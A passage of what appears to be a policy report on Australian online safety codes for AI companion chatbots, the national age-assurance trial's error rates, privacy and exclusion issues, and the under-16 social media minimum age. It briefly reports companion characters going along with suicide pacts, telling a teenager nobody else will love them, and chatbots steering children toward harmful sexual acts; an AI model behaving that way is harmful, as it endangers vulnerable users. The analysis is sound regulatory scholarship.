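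Its main purpose is romance, so the company has to assess all five kinds of material. (If nearly all conversations were explicit, eSafety could argue that Rosewood's main purpose was to generate sexual material, which would make it Tier 1 automatically.) A plausible assessment would look like this:

| Kind of material | What the company finds | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact sexually explicit material | The app allows it, and thousands of teenagers use the same characters | 1 |
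| Online pornography | A filter blocks most nude pictures, but testers sometimes get past it | 2 |
| Self-harm material | Characters never raise suicide, but some go along with a user who proposes a suicide pact | 2 |
| High-impact violence material | The picture tool produces only a painted style and refuses gore | 3 |
| Violence instruction material | Characters reliably refuse | 3 |

The simplest way for the company to comply is to admit only adults, which means teenagers lose access to the app. An age check at sign-up satisfies the Tier 1 duty on explicit text, and also the Tier 2 duties on nude pictures and self-harm material, where it is one of two options. This code does not require the company to fix the characters that go along with a suicide pact when the user is an adult, although some of those replies could be severe enough to fall under the standard.

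Rosewood could instead keep its teenage users and put only the explicit scenes behind an age check. eSafety's guidance allows this design if it reasonably keeps children away from the restricted material. Everyone would start in a default version without explicit scenes, and only users who passed the check could switch them on. Rosewood would have to make sure that characters in the default version refused to take part in explicit scenes, even when a teenager escalated a love scene in small steps. It would probably try to prevent nude pictures and self-harm material by filtering them for all users, testing the filters regularly and fixing faults promptly.

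The company could also remove explicit scenes for all users instead of checking ages. It would build the filters, confirm that they worked and repeat its risk assessment. If the remaining risk of explicit text was moderate, the app would be in Tier 2, and the company would have to keep testing and fixing its model. If the likelihood was very low for all five kinds, the app would leave the high impact category. But until the filters worked, Rosewood would still be in Tier 1 for explicit text, and running it without an age check would breach the code.

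In all three designs, the company must also stop sexual role-play with child characters, whoever the user is. If the app is designed to exclude explicit scenes, a later switch to a more permissive model could allow them, and the company would then have to assess the app again.

None of these designs deals with a character that tells a teenager nobody else will ever love them, because that message isn't one of the five kinds.

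### What counts as a breach

Under the common terms, the clause on prevention requires reasonable systems rather than a guaranteed result, even though it calls for systems "that prevent the service from being used" to generate restricted material. The presence of restricted material on a service, or the fact that a particular user saw it, "does not of itself establish" a breach. The terms also state that measures to detect or control exposure may not succeed in every case.

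If Rosewood's filter fails once and a 15-year-old receives an explicit scene, that alone is not a breach. eSafety would look at why the filter failed. A company that had never tested it, or had ignored ten earlier reports of the same fault, would be in a weak position. eSafety's public fact sheet, *Age-Restricted Material Codes*, describes the target as "systemic safety failures" and lists chatbots that can generate sexually explicit and other harmful material among eSafety's first priorities for 2026. eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online* is similarly moderate, saying that services must take "meaningful steps".

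The provider must show that its steps are reasonable. The common terms list the relevant factors: the importance of protecting children, the level of risk, the size and capacity of the company, and human rights, including freedom of expression and privacy. They also allow that taking no steps on a measure may be appropriate in some cases. If a provider relies on technical or practical obstacles, eSafety can demand a report that justifies that reliance and describes what the provider did instead.

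The codes do not require anyone to monitor private communications between end-users. A companion provider cannot rely on this exemption to avoid filtering its chatbot's replies, because a chat with a character has only one end-user, the human. Separate exemptions protect encryption and prevent the codes from overriding privacy law.

Repeated failures can also matter because a provider that stays out of the high impact category has to keep the likelihood of restricted outputs very low, and every failure is evidence that it has not. There is no figure for "very low", and it is unclear whether the likelihood should be measured per reply or across the whole service. If an app sends a million replies a day and one in 100,000 is a restricted reply that its filter missed, users receive ten such replies every day. eSafety's guidance refers to the likelihood of this "occurring on the service". Taken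 literally, that wording would put every large chatbot in the high impact category, because each will eventually produce a restricted output. eSafety probably doesn't intend this, since its guidance treats staying out of the category as achievable, but providers have to guess how low the likelihood must be.

*Phase 2 Online Safety Codes*, a note by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, contrasts the "reasonable" steps in these codes with the "clear prohibitions" of the first phase. The contrast is real but easy to overstate, because the standard on unlawful material also has a section on whether compliance is technically feasible and practicable.

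The codes were more lenient at first. A provider that eSafety found non-compliant could avoid a breach by showing that it had reasonable grounds and was making progress towards full compliance by 9 September 2026. That period has ended, but eSafety cannot require the first formal compliance reports before March 2027. Until then, it relies on complaints, its own tests and its other powers to demand information.

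### How the wording arose

The industry associations published their drafts for comment from 22 October to 22 November 2024, according to eSafety. Final versions were due on 19 December, but the associations asked for and received two extensions. They submitted seven codes on 28 February 2025 and the eighth, for app stores, on 27 March.

eSafety later published the reasons for Inman Grant's warning in April that the drafts would probably fail. One was that they did too little about chatbots and companions that simulate sexual interactions with children. She also objected that the drafts left safety largely to parents, who would have to switch on protections that should have been on by default, and that key codes had no age checks. eSafety had raised similar concerns about several earlier drafts since October 2024, so the associations had had months of warning. She gave them until 20 May to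 submit revised codes.

The eSafety Commissioner still found the revised drafts too weak on chatbots. When she registered three codes in June, eSafety reported that she had asked for stronger protection around AI companions in some of the other six. She cited school nurses' reports that chatbots were directing children to engage in harmful sexual acts. The industry associations had by then indicated that they would make some of the changes, and she said she would start work on mandatory standards if the result did not satisfy her. She hoped to decide by the end of July but did not register the six codes until 9 September.

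The registered text addresses each of the April objections. The category of high-impact sexually explicit material covers written role-play, which a definition based on images would miss. The provider is responsible whether or not a parent changes any settings. Age checks are compulsory at Tier 1. In return, the drafters kept considerable flexibility through the tests of reasonableness and feasibility, the choice at Tier 2, the provider's control of its own risk assessment, and the rule that one exposure does not prove a breach.

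### The objection that the codes restrict lawful speech

eSafety quoted Inman Grant describing the target of the codes as "lawful but awful" content. That phrase invites an objection. Adults may legally read and write most of this material, and Parliament has not banned it. The detailed restrictions come from trade associations, which drafted them under pressure from a regulator, and Parliament cannot disallow them as it could a standard. The providers that apply them have good reason to be cautious. Blocking a borderline love scene costs a company little, while allowing one might bring an investigation, so adults and older teenagers may lose more than the codes require.

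*Australian Regulator Takes Aim at Chatbots* (2025), an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, quotes the same phrase but mainly argues that evidence of harm from chatbots in Australia was limited and that the regulator relied on anecdotes and a few highly publicised cases. It gives the example of the Education Minister, who spoke of chatbots bullying children at the launch of a government-commissioned review of anti-bullying measures, though the review did not mention chatbots. The article also disputes that the Commissioner is an independent regulator, describing her as a public servant who carries out a popular government policy.

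AEI was largely right about the evidence in October 2025, before eSafety's survey found that a minority of young users receive sexual or harmful replies. Its argument about independence is weaker. eSafety enforces government policy, but the Federal Court ruled against the Commissioner in the X Corp case, and a provider can ask a tribunal to review a direction to comply.

eSafety's main reply is that the codes do not stop adults from accessing legal material. Its fact sheet adds that they do not require government ID or any particular method of checking age. eSafety also stresses that industry wrote the rules, so that they represent what the industry "considers to be proportionate and feasible", and that the common terms protect freedom of expression. The industry bodies have supported the codes in public. AAP's *Crackdown on lawful but awful content to protect kids* quoted Jennifer Duxbury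 of DIGI, one of the associations that drafted them, as saying that families would get stronger protections "without losing the benefits of digital services".

The argument from industry authorship is the least convincing part of this reply, because the trade associations wrote the final text under threat of a mandatory standard. The companies may well have accepted the result, but that does not show what they would have thought proportionate without the threat. The associations also do not represent adult users, so the argument does not extend to those users. Parliament does retain some oversight. In August 2025 the Senate sent the implementation of the search engine code to a committee for inquiry.

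The reply about adults' access is stronger because it is correct about what the codes require. No clause prohibits an adult from generating explicit text, and eSafety must consider freedom of expression when it judges whether a provider's steps were reasonable. But the codes don't give adults a right to the material. A Tier 2 provider can comply by blocking it for everyone, and a Tier 1 provider can reach the same position by filtering and reassessing its app. A company that runs a romance app may well block explicit role-play for adults too if it finds age checks expensive or expects customers to refuse them.

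## How age checks work and what the national trial found

A provider that wants to limit explicit role-play to adults has to find out which users are adults. Any method of doing this is called age assurance. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part A Main Report* (2025), from a government-funded trial, distinguishes verification, estimation and inference, and covers parental methods separately.

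### Four ways to establish an age

**Age verification** starts from a recorded date of birth. The user submits an identity document, such as a passport, or the checking company looks up a trusted record. The company then confirms that the date belongs to the person holding the phone, often by comparing a live selfie with the photo on the document. It calculates the person's age and sends the chatbot provider a result, which can be just "over 18".

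Verification can get a user's age wrong if the user presents someone else's genuine document. Several suppliers in the trial could not check documents against live government databases to see whether the owner had reported them lost or stolen. In tests by mystery shoppers, who posed as ordinary customers, the best verification systems wrongly passed 2.95 per cent of users and wrongly rejected 3.07 per cent. Verification also does not work for people without a suitable record, including many children.

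**Age estimation** estimates a user's age from their physical features or movements. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D Age Estimation* (2025) describes four steps: the user takes a selfie, a model trained on faces of known age analyses features such as skin texture and bone structure, the system returns an estimated age or a yes-or-no answer, and the system deletes the image. One supplier, Needemand, used hand movements instead of faces.

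An age estimate always has a margin of error, so the check is least reliable for users close to the age limit. Bad lighting, odd angles and partly covered faces make estimates less accurate. Users can also try to fool the system by showing the camera a photo, a pre-recorded video or a deepfake, or by bypassing the camera and feeding altered video straight into the software. Most suppliers had defences against fakes shown to the camera, but their defences against video fed into the software were less mature.

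**Age inference** uses facts about a person other than a date of birth or a face. School enrolment, purchases, email metadata and patterns of device use can all indicate an age range. The system links these facts to the user, applies a rule or a model, and reports whether the user is probably over the age limit. It errs when the facts are wrong, when they belong to another member of the household, or when the reasoning is poor. A new account provides little evidence. A chatbot can also use the conversation, since a user who asks for help with Year 9 homework is probably about 14, but this means analysing private chats.

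**Parental confirmation** relies on an adult who knows the child. A service can ask a parent for consent when a child tries to do something, or a parent can set controls on a device or account in advance. Neither gives the provider independent evidence of age, so it has to trust that the person giving consent or setting the controls is an adult and the child's parent. The Age Check Certification Scheme rates its confidence in parental controls as low. Parental approval is of little use at an 18+ gate because the child is still under 18, although a phone set up for a child could send apps a signal to treat the user as a child.

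Suppliers often combine methods. They commonly estimate age from a selfie first and ask for a document only if the estimate is close to the age limit.

### The national trial

The Australian Government commissioned and paid for the trial through its communications department. The government calls the Age Check Certification Scheme, the British company that ran the trial, "an independent provider". The company was independent of the department and eSafety, but less clearly independent of the industry, because its business is auditing and certifying age-check products. Its report lists Yoti, VerifyMy and Luciditi among the participants it had audited or certified. An ethics committee and an impartiality panel oversaw the work. Toby Walsh, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of New South Wales, reviewed and approved of the trial's design, but that review did not cover its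 results.

The trial covered more than 60 technologies from 48 suppliers. About 1,250 to 1,300 students took part at 11 schools in five states and territories. The trial ran 11,934 age verification tests with 24 suppliers and more than 27,000 facial image tests with 13 age estimation suppliers. Laboratory testers also sent the estimation systems over 1,100 selfies of people aged 14 to 23, along with images from the schools. Most of the testing took place between March and June 2025.

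The national trial's first headline finding was that age assurance can be done in Australia "privately, efficiently and effectively". In *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings*, the Australian Government went further, announcing that the trial had found the technology "effective in protecting young Australians from explicit and age-inappropriate content online". The trial measured how well products established a person's age. It did not test whether they protected young people, since it did not follow children to see whether their exposure to harmful material fell afterwards.

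The trial also did not assess whether any product complied with Australian law or decide what error rate is acceptable. It did not test every supplier in the same way, which is partly why the Age Check Certification Scheme refused to produce league tables.

The estimation report does not mention companion apps, and nothing in it suggests that one took part in the trial. It describes deployments on social media, in shops, in games and in parental controls, and gives Meta and Snap as examples of platforms. The trial mainly tested companies that sell age checks, so its results apply to a companion app only if the app's operator buys a similar product and uses similar settings.

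### Accuracy at 16 and 18

When the age limit was set to 16, the facial systems let through 73 per cent of 15-year-olds, 59 per cent of 14-year-olds, 38 per cent of 13-year-olds and 25 per cent of younger children. These figures combine results from six suppliers. The Age Check Certification Scheme excluded two others because they performed consistently badly at this age limit.

The accompanying text discusses only the opposite error, in which the systems rejected eligible users, and it misstates the rates. It gives 8.5 per cent for 16-year-olds and 2.6 per cent for 17-year-olds, but the table shows 13.9 and 8.7 per cent.

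The report also gives the mean absolute error for each age group, which is the average gap between estimated and true age in either direction. It was about 2.2 years for users aged 16 and 17, 2.4 years for those aged 18 to 20, over three years for children aged 10 to 12, and nearly four years for adults aged 21 to 30. The best systems had a mean error of 1.3 to 1.5 years overall. A two-year error can change the result of an 18+ check for a 17-year-old, but not for a 30-year-old.

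For the gate that matters most to companions, 18, the report has no equivalent table. Its main statistic is that most systems correctly accepted at least 92 per cent of eligible users at 18+ "when estimated age ≥ 19", which reveals nothing about how many children passed. The figures are in separate reports on each supplier. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Age Estimation Test Report* (2025) for Persona, and its counterparts for Yoti and VerifyMy, break down the laboratory results by single year of age:

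| True age | Persona: passed at 18 | Yoti: passed at 18 | VerifyMy: passed at 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 8% | 3% | 2% |
| 15 | 10% | 4% | 4% |
| 16 | 34% | 16% | 9% |
| 17 | 53% | 27% | 6% |
| 18 | 74% | 47% | 18% |
| 19 | 63% | 50% | 3% |
| 20 | 75% | 68% | 8% |
| 25 and over | 100% | 100% | 79% |

None of the three could separate 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds well. Persona passed about half of the 17-year-olds. VerifyMy stopped nearly all of them, but it also stopped most adults up to age 23 and a fifth of those aged 25 or over.

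VerifyMy's results also depended heavily on the version of its product. The company supplied an upgraded model for the laboratory tests in July 2025, after the school tests had finished. In schools, the older model let 60 per cent of 14-year-olds through an age check set at 16, while the newer one let 6 per cent through in the laboratory. But the newer model wrongly stopped 79 per cent of 16-year-olds, compared with 8 per cent for the older model in schools, where only 24 students of that age took part. The test conditions differed as well as the model, but most of the apparent gain in protecting children seems to come from a stricter setting rather than more accurate age estimates.

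All the laboratory figures are for a single attempt with a still photograph and no safety margin. A live product would normally add a margin, a check that the face belongs to a real person in front of the camera, and rules on how often a user may try again. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Age Assurance Data Access Study* similarly concludes that facial tools have improved a great deal but still struggle to distinguish between users who are close in age. It attributes this to a shortage of good training and testing data, especially for children.

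### An example with 100,000 users

Suppose a companion app has 100,000 users, and each takes one selfie. So that the trial's error rates can be applied, suppose also that 10,000 users are under 18, with 2,000 at each age from 13 to 17. The adults are 5,000 people at each age from 18 to 23 and 60,000 aged 25 or over. The example leaves out 24-year-olds because the trial published no figures for them.

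With an age threshold of 18, Persona's system passes 4.7 per cent of 13-year-olds, 7.5 per cent of 14-year-olds, 9.7 per cent of 15-year-olds, 34.1 per cent of 16-year-olds and 52.7 per cent of 17-year-olds. At these rates, it would let through about 2,170 of 10,000 children, with 2,000 at each age. By the same method, it would wrongly estimate about 4,950 adults to be under 18 and ask them for more proof.

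| System | Gate at 18: children who pass | Gate at 18: adults challenged | Gate at 20: children who pass | Gate at 20: adults challenged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 2,170 | 4,950 | 470 | 10,300 |
| Yoti | 1,060 | 7,240 | 220 | 15,100 |
| VerifyMy | 410 | 38,300 | 130 | More than 39,000 |

Without a margin, the Persona check would still reduce the share of children from 10 per cent of the app's users to about 2.5 per cent of those it admitted on the first attempt. About 1,740 of the 2,170 children who got through would be 16 or 17, but around 440 would be 13 to 15, with access to the explicit version of the app.

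The last two columns add a safety margin, which the trial calls a buffer. The app still aims to admit everyone aged 18 or over, but it accepts a selfie on its own only if the system estimates that the user is at least 20. The trial did not test a gate at 20, so the figures in these columns are approximations, based on the assumption that a user's chance of passing depends on how far their age is from the gate. For example, a 17-year-old is assumed to be as likely to pass a gate at 20 as a 15-year-old is to pass a gate at 18. This assumption is only roughly true, because Yoti passed 57 per cent of users who were one year too young for a gate at 16, but 27 per cent of those one year too young for a gate at 18.

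The trial's figures confirm the direction and rough size of the effect. If the legal limit were 16 and a service set its threshold at 18 instead, the share of 15-year-olds passing Persona's check would fall from 61 to 10 per cent, but the share of 16-year-olds wrongly stopped would rise from 18 to 66 per cent.

A wider margin lets fewer children through but challenges more adults. According to a company white paper covered in Biometric Update's *Yoti shows further facial age estimation accuracy gains ahead of OSA deadline*, Yoti's system correctly estimates 99.3 per cent of those aged 13 to 17 as under 21. At that rate, a gate at 21 would let through about 70 of the 10,000 children. The app would also have to challenge most of its 15,000 adults aged 18 to 20, because an accurate estimate would put them under 21.

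Users challenged by the selfie check can still go on to a document check. If all 10,300 adults challenged by Persona at a gate of 20 did so, and the best verification systems performed as they did with the mystery shoppers, about 315 would still be wrongly refused. If the 9,530 children who failed the selfie check also tried, about 280 would get through, bringing the total number of children admitted to roughly 750. These estimates are uncertain because the mystery shoppers differ from real users, such as teenagers using an older sibling's passport. The example also leaves out adults who give up when asked for a document, and the company may lose more adults this way than through wrongful refusals.

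The Age Check Certification Scheme accepts most of this. It says that expecting estimation to enforce an exact age without a margin or a second method is "a fundamental misunderstanding". It recommends a margin of two to three years. In its example, a service accepts users estimated at 21 or over, rejects those estimated under 15 and asks everyone in between for more evidence. It also interprets the draft international standard for age assurance as not recommending estimation on its own for high-risk uses. A companion that can generate explicit role-play could plausibly count as a high-risk use.

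### Errors by sex, skin tone and background

The estimation report notes that some systems were less accurate for female-presenting users near an age limit, but it gives no error rates by sex, so the size of the difference is unknown.

The average error in age estimates was 2.55 years for the lightest-skinned group, 2.60 for the middle group and 3.01 for the darkest. The Age Check Certification Scheme judged fairness using the "four-fifths rule" from American employment practice, which allows a gap of up to about 20 per cent. The darkest-skinned group's error was 11 per cent above the average of the three groups, so the systems passed.

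Average error was a poor choice of test, because an age gate either admits a person or stops them. At a gate of 18, Persona wrongly passed 14 per cent of the lightest-skinned children and 23 per cent of the darkest-skinned. For Yoti the figures were 5 and 10 per cent. The gaps were larger at a gate of 16, with 22 and 43 per cent for Persona, and 21 and 37 per cent for Yoti. The figures for the darkest-skinned children at 16 are based on fewer than 100 children for each supplier, and the groups may have differed in age as well as skin tone. But both products showed the same pattern, and the estimation report acknowledges that false positives by skin tone deserve a closer look.

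At 18, both products also challenged dark-skinned adults less often than light-skinned adults, which suggests that they tended to overestimate the age of dark-skinned users. This would make the checks easier for dark-skinned adults but leave dark-skinned children less protected. VerifyMy did not show this pattern, and its wrongful pass rate was 2 to 4 per cent in every group.

The main report also found "no substantial difference" in outcomes for First Nations people. The estimation report is more careful, saying that the samples were too small and that more testing is needed. A Guardian analysis of the trial's data, covered in Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial's statement on bias called into question in data analysis*, found that age estimation was less accurate for people with an Indigenous or south-east Asian background. The software was more likely to mistake young people from these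 groups for adults, and adults from these groups for children.

### What chatbot providers introduced

Two of the best-known services moved beyond self-declared ages in the months before the codes took effect in March 2026. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters. It said it would identify those users with its own model and outside tools, including Persona. In January 2026 OpenAI began introducing age prediction in ChatGPT. The system uses signals such as the account's age and the times of day it is active to infer whether a user is probably under 18, and applies stricter settings if so. Adults who are misclassified can restore full access through a check by Persona.

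ChatGPT first infers a user's age and requests a face or document check only if it flags the user as possibly under 18, rather than requiring a selfie from everyone at sign-up. Most adults therefore never have to show their face. But a 15-year-old wrongly classified as an adult is never checked, so the trial's error rates for facial checks apply only to users who have already been flagged. The system's effectiveness depends mainly on the inference, and a teenager who talks to a chatbot late at night may look much like an adult who does the same.

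Outsiders can easily mistake one age-check method for another. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part A* described Snap's own system as biometric, and the trial's organisers had to publish an erratum because the system uses behavioural information.

### Privacy

A leak from a companion's age check could connect a name or a face with sexual role-play, or with messages about self-harm. The best design therefore has a separate company check the user's age and send back only a yes or no, so that the checking company never sees the chats and the companion's operator never sees the identity document. In the trial, 18 of the 24 verification suppliers could return an answer such as "over 18" with no other details. The main report also found that separate checking companies more clearly limited their use of data to the age check.

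The trial's most worrying evidence concerns data retention. Most suppliers of facial estimation deleted the image at once, and two could process it on the user's own device. But a minority kept facial images to audit accuracy, kept numerical descriptions of faces, or logged how close a user had come to the age limit. A minority of verification suppliers retained full biometric or document data for every user. Some were building tools, without being asked, that would let regulators, police or coroners retrace how a person had proved their age. The Age Check Certification Scheme believed these suppliers were guessing, without guidance, at what regulators might one day want.

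The codes could add to the temptation to keep detailed logs, because logs are an easy way for a provider to show that its age check was reasonable. Aggregate error rates would also show this, with much less risk.

The trial's reassuring findings on privacy are also based on weaker evidence than its findings on accuracy. Testers checked whether results revealed unnecessary personal information, but judged privacy and security mostly from suppliers' own statements and interviews. According to the reports on individual suppliers, live testing of these features was "beyond the scope" of the trial. The main report still describes suppliers' claims as independently validated.

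Electronic Frontiers Australia's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Final Report Released* complains more broadly that the trial's preliminary report and press release contained gaps and "technology friendly claims", some of them contrary to the evidence. The digital rights group's chair, John Pane, resigned from the trial's advisory board over the two documents in August 2025, and the group said the final report vindicated it. The discrepancies over rejection rates and First Nations users lend some support to its criticism. They do not undermine the detailed tables, which list errors openly and provide most of the evidence used by the trial's critics.

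eSafety's reply that the codes do not require government ID is correct, and facial estimation does give a provider a way to avoid documents for most adults. It does not help everyone, because any sensible safety margin sends some adults on to a second check, and for them a document may be the only practical option.

### Exclusion

The people sent to that second check are often those least able to complete it. In the example, about two-thirds of the adults Persona challenges at a gate of 20 are aged 18 to 20. The Age Check Certification Scheme notes that younger users are less likely to hold official identity documents. Recent migrants and some First Nations people are also less likely to hold them. The trial also found that gaps persist in remote communities, where people may lack both the original records and a reliable connection.

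Some suppliers had tried to solve this by accepting records issued by a community or by enrolling people in person. A small AI companion company is unlikely to arrange either, but it can choose a supplier that offers several ways to prove age, such as through a document, a bank or a mobile phone company. It can also let users contest a wrong result. If it doesn't, some adults will lose access to lawful material because they look young and have no passport.

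Most people excluded by an age check lose only access to explicit fiction, which a critic may reasonably call tolerable. The loss is more serious if the check covers the whole app, because a 19-year-old who fails it also loses the companion they use for company. The codes allow apps to leave a safe version open to everyone, which avoids most of that harm.

### Whether age checks suit chatbots at all

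The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, argues that age verification has been wrongly carried over from social media to chatbots. The argument has some merit. A social network doesn't write its users' posts, so keeping young children off it is one of the few complete protections available. But a chatbot's provider controls the model that generates every reply, so it can make those replies safe for everyone without needing to know which users are children.

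Australia's codes are partly consistent with that reasoning, because a provider whose filters work well enough does not have to check ages. A provider that still has to check them is more like a seller of pornography than a social network, and age limits on pornography are older than social media. ITIF's objection therefore applies more strongly to a law that requires every chatbot to check ages than to these codes.

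Ruling out age checks would also force a provider either to give everyone safe replies, denying explicit fiction to adults who want it, or to give everyone explicit replies, including children. An imperfect check with a margin is a way to avoid that choice.

It may work less well against determined teenagers. The trial found it hard, but "not entirely impossible", to deceive the facial systems with a deepfake. A teenager could more easily ask an older brother to pose for the selfie. Checking that the face is live would not prevent this, because the brother is really in front of the camera. A document check that compares the selfie with the ID photo would also fail if he supplies both.

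One-off age checks are also particularly unreliable for AI companions, because people return to the same character for months, often on a device shared with family. A selfie at sign-up shows only who held the phone that day. To know who is chatting later, the provider has to repeat the check or analyse the conversations, and both are more intrusive than the original selfie.

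## The social media minimum age and why companions mostly fall outside it

Australia's social media minimum age is a separate rule that also relies on age checks. Since 10 December 2025, it has required certain platforms to take reasonable steps to stop Australians under 16 from having accounts. The rule does not cover most AI companions, because Parliament wrote it for services that connect people with each other.

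### The legal test

Under the Online Safety Act and the minister's rules, as eSafety's *How to assess if a service is an age-restricted social media platform* explains, a service is age-restricted if it meets all of these conditions:

- its sole purpose, or a significant purpose, is to enable online social interaction between two or more end-users
- it lets end-users link to or interact with each other
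- it lets end-users post material
- it has a "recommender feature" or a "logged-in feature"
- people in Australia can access its material
- the minister's rules do not exclude it

The word "significant" makes this test wider than the "sole or primary purpose" test for a social media service. According to the Minister for Communications' *Explanatory Statement* (2025), an age-restricted platform can therefore also be a designated internet service. Most companion apps are in that category, which does not by itself exclude them from the minimum age rules.

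The minister added the condition about features in March 2026 to aim the rule at services designed to hold people's attention. *Social media minimum age restrictions* (Gascoyne, Sivell and Grassi, 2026) describes how the condition works. A recommender feature uses information linked to users' accounts to select material for them, as a "for you" feed does. A logged-in feature is one that users need an account to reach: an endless feed, a display of likes or views, or disappearing posts. A feature counts even if it is off by default.

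The 2025 Rules exclude eight classes of service. Six depend on the service's sole or primary purpose: messaging and calls, online games with other users, information about products, professional networking, education, and health. The other two cover services with a significant purpose of connecting schools with families, or health care providers with patients. eSafety gives more weight to how people use a service than to how its provider describes it. The minister excluded these classes because they pose fewer harms, but said explicitly that this did not mean they were endorsed as safe.

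### One person and a bot

A private conversation between a child and a bot fails several of the conditions. Only one end-user takes part, the child's messages reach no other user, and there is nobody else to link to. An app that offers only such conversations therefore doesn't need an exclusion to fall outside the minimum age. If it suggested new characters based on past chats, that would probably count as a recommender feature, but meeting that one condition wouldn't be enough to bring the app under the minimum age.

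Leaving most companions outside the rule is slightly odd, given the reasons for it. The harms the minister listed as targets include social isolation, lost sleep and addictive behaviour caused by manipulative design. eSafety's guidance describes how online services encourage feelings of "friendship, companionship and camaraderie". A companion app can encourage the same feelings, but the test concerns feelings towards other people on the service.

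### Feeds, shared characters and group chats

It is less clear whether the minimum age applies to a companion app with social features. Suppose Rosewood, the invented romance app, let users publish characters, follow each other, and post excerpts from their chats in a public feed with comments and likes. Users could then post, link and interact, and the feed or the like counts would probably satisfy the condition on features. Any dispute would be about whether social interaction was a significant purpose of the app.

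eSafety interprets "significant" as important and meaningful, not incidental. It suggests looking at how many people use the social features, how long they spend on them, and whether they would stay if the features disappeared. If nine in ten Rosewood users never opened the feed, the company would have a reasonable argument. It would not be conclusive, because eSafety says a provider cannot simply rely on the users who don't socialise, and should presume the purpose is significant if in doubt.

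Rosewood could not solve the problem by hiding the feed from under-16s, because eSafety assesses the purpose of the service as a whole and gives no meaningful weight to age limits on particular features.

Published characters are harder to classify. eSafety defines online social interaction to include even passive engagement with other users' material. A character that one user writes and shares is arguably such material, so on a broad reading everyone who chats with it is interacting socially with its author. The obvious objection is that a model, not the author, generates the replies. That objection is strong if users never learn who wrote the character, but weaker if the character comes with its author's profile, follower count and comments.

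Whether the minimum age applies to an app with group chats depends on what else the app offers. If people use it mainly to message friends and occasionally bring in a bot, the messaging exclusion should apply. According to the minister, that exclusion would be unlikely to apply if the app had public chat rooms. If group chats are a minor extra in an app that people use to talk to characters, social interaction may not be a significant purpose of the app.

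eSafety has not published an assessment of any named companion service under this test. Neither list in eSafety's *Social media 'ban' or delay FAQs*, last updated on 1 April 2026, includes one. The ten platforms that eSafety considers age-restricted are Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. Those it considers outside the rule include Discord, Messenger, Pinterest, Roblox and WhatsApp. eSafety's online guide to Character.AI carries a general notice about the minimum age but does not classify the app.

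Companions could still come under the minimum age. Biometric Update's *Big social media platforms all covered by Australian social ban* reported in October 2025 that eSafety's "dynamic list" might come to include chatbots. But eSafety's lists are only its opinion. Unless the minister has made a rule about a service, a court decides whether it is age-restricted, as eSafety's *Which platforms are age-restricted?* (2025) says. The minister could also name companions as age-restricted if this is reasonably necessary to minimise harm to under-16s, according to Fraser and Griffiths's briefing for members of Parliament, *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Bill 2024* (2024). The minister must first seek eSafety's advice, and Parliament can disallow the rule.

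### Chatbots inside restricted platforms

If a chatbot is available only to people logged in to Instagram, a 14-year-old who loses their account also loses the chatbot. This is a side effect of the minimum age, which doesn't regulate what the chatbot generates. Meta can still offer that child a chatbot in Messenger or WhatsApp, and a child without an X account may still be able to use Grok in its own app. If one login opens several services, eSafety expects the company to block the child from the restricted one, not to delete the whole account.

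### What "reasonable steps" means

The Act does not define reasonable steps, and eSafety's guidelines on them are not binding law. eSafety expects platforms to find and remove existing accounts held by under-16s, prevent new ones, counter workarounds and correct mistakes. A platform cannot rely only on the birthdate a user types in, but it does not have to check everyone. For example, Meta can assume that someone who has had a Facebook account since 2006 is over 16. A platform may accept government ID but must offer a reasonable alternative.

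eSafety recommends a "waterfall" of methods: a 15-year-old who passes a selfie check but whose account still looks like a child's should then face a bank or document check.

Like the codes, the rule concerns a provider's systems, so the presence of some children does not prove a breach. eSafety (2026) explained in July that to win a penalty in court, it has to analyse the steps available to each platform, their effectiveness, cost and other effects, and the steps the platform took.

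### The first year's evidence

The largest numbers come from the platforms. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a compliance update published in March, totals figures that eSafety legally required ten platforms to provide and summarises a survey of parents. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), the first report from a two-year evaluation with Stanford University's Social Media Lab, tracks the same children before and after the rule. Two later figures come from news reports. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) covers a *JAMA Pediatrics* study by researchers at James Cook and Deakin universities, and The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026) gives Meta's figure.

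| Measure | Date | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts removed or restricted | Mid-December 2025 | Counts by ten platforms | About 4.7 million |
| Further accounts blocked | Early March 2026 | Counts by platforms | More than 300,000 |
| Children with their own account, according to parents | 19 January to 2 February 2026 | 898 parents of children aged 8 to 15, asked about before and after | 49.7% before, 31.3% after |
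| Children with an account they had used in the past four weeks | November–December 2025 and March–April 2026 | The same 803 children aged 10 to 15, surveyed twice | 52.4% before, 42.1% after |
| Children who used a restricted platform, with or without an account | Same | Same | 85.9% before, 81.5% after |
| Teenagers who kept or created an account | July 2026 | 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15 | 105 of 136 |
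| Facebook and Instagram accounts removed | First year, announced December 2026 | Count by Meta | 1,536,000 |

The figure of 4.7 million is nearly twice the number of Australians aged 10 to 17, so it counts accounts rather than children. One child may have had several accounts, and some accounts were inactive. eSafety warns against using the figure to judge whether platforms complied.

The evaluation gives the best estimate of the effect on children because it surveyed the same children twice. Account ownership fell by about 10 percentage points, or a fifth. But 37 per cent of the children had an account in both surveys, about seven in ten of those who started with one. Another 13 per cent lost or gave up all their accounts, though most of them kept using the platforms without one. Only 3 per cent of the sample had stopped using the platforms altogether. Five per cent had an account in the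 second survey but not the first.

Parents reported a larger fall of 18 points, but their survey included younger children and relied on parents' memory of the earlier period. Parents may also have known less about their children's social media use by then. In the evaluation, among children who used social media, the share whose parents were unaware of it rose from 23.3 to 33.3 per cent. Some children may have begun to hide their use, or parents may have assumed the rule was working.

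The evaluation found that most children who still had an account had kept it without an elaborate workaround. Half of them said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Thirty-seven per cent had an account that listed them as 16 or over, and 18 per cent said an age check had got their age wrong. Only 7 per cent had used a VPN, software that can hide a user's location.

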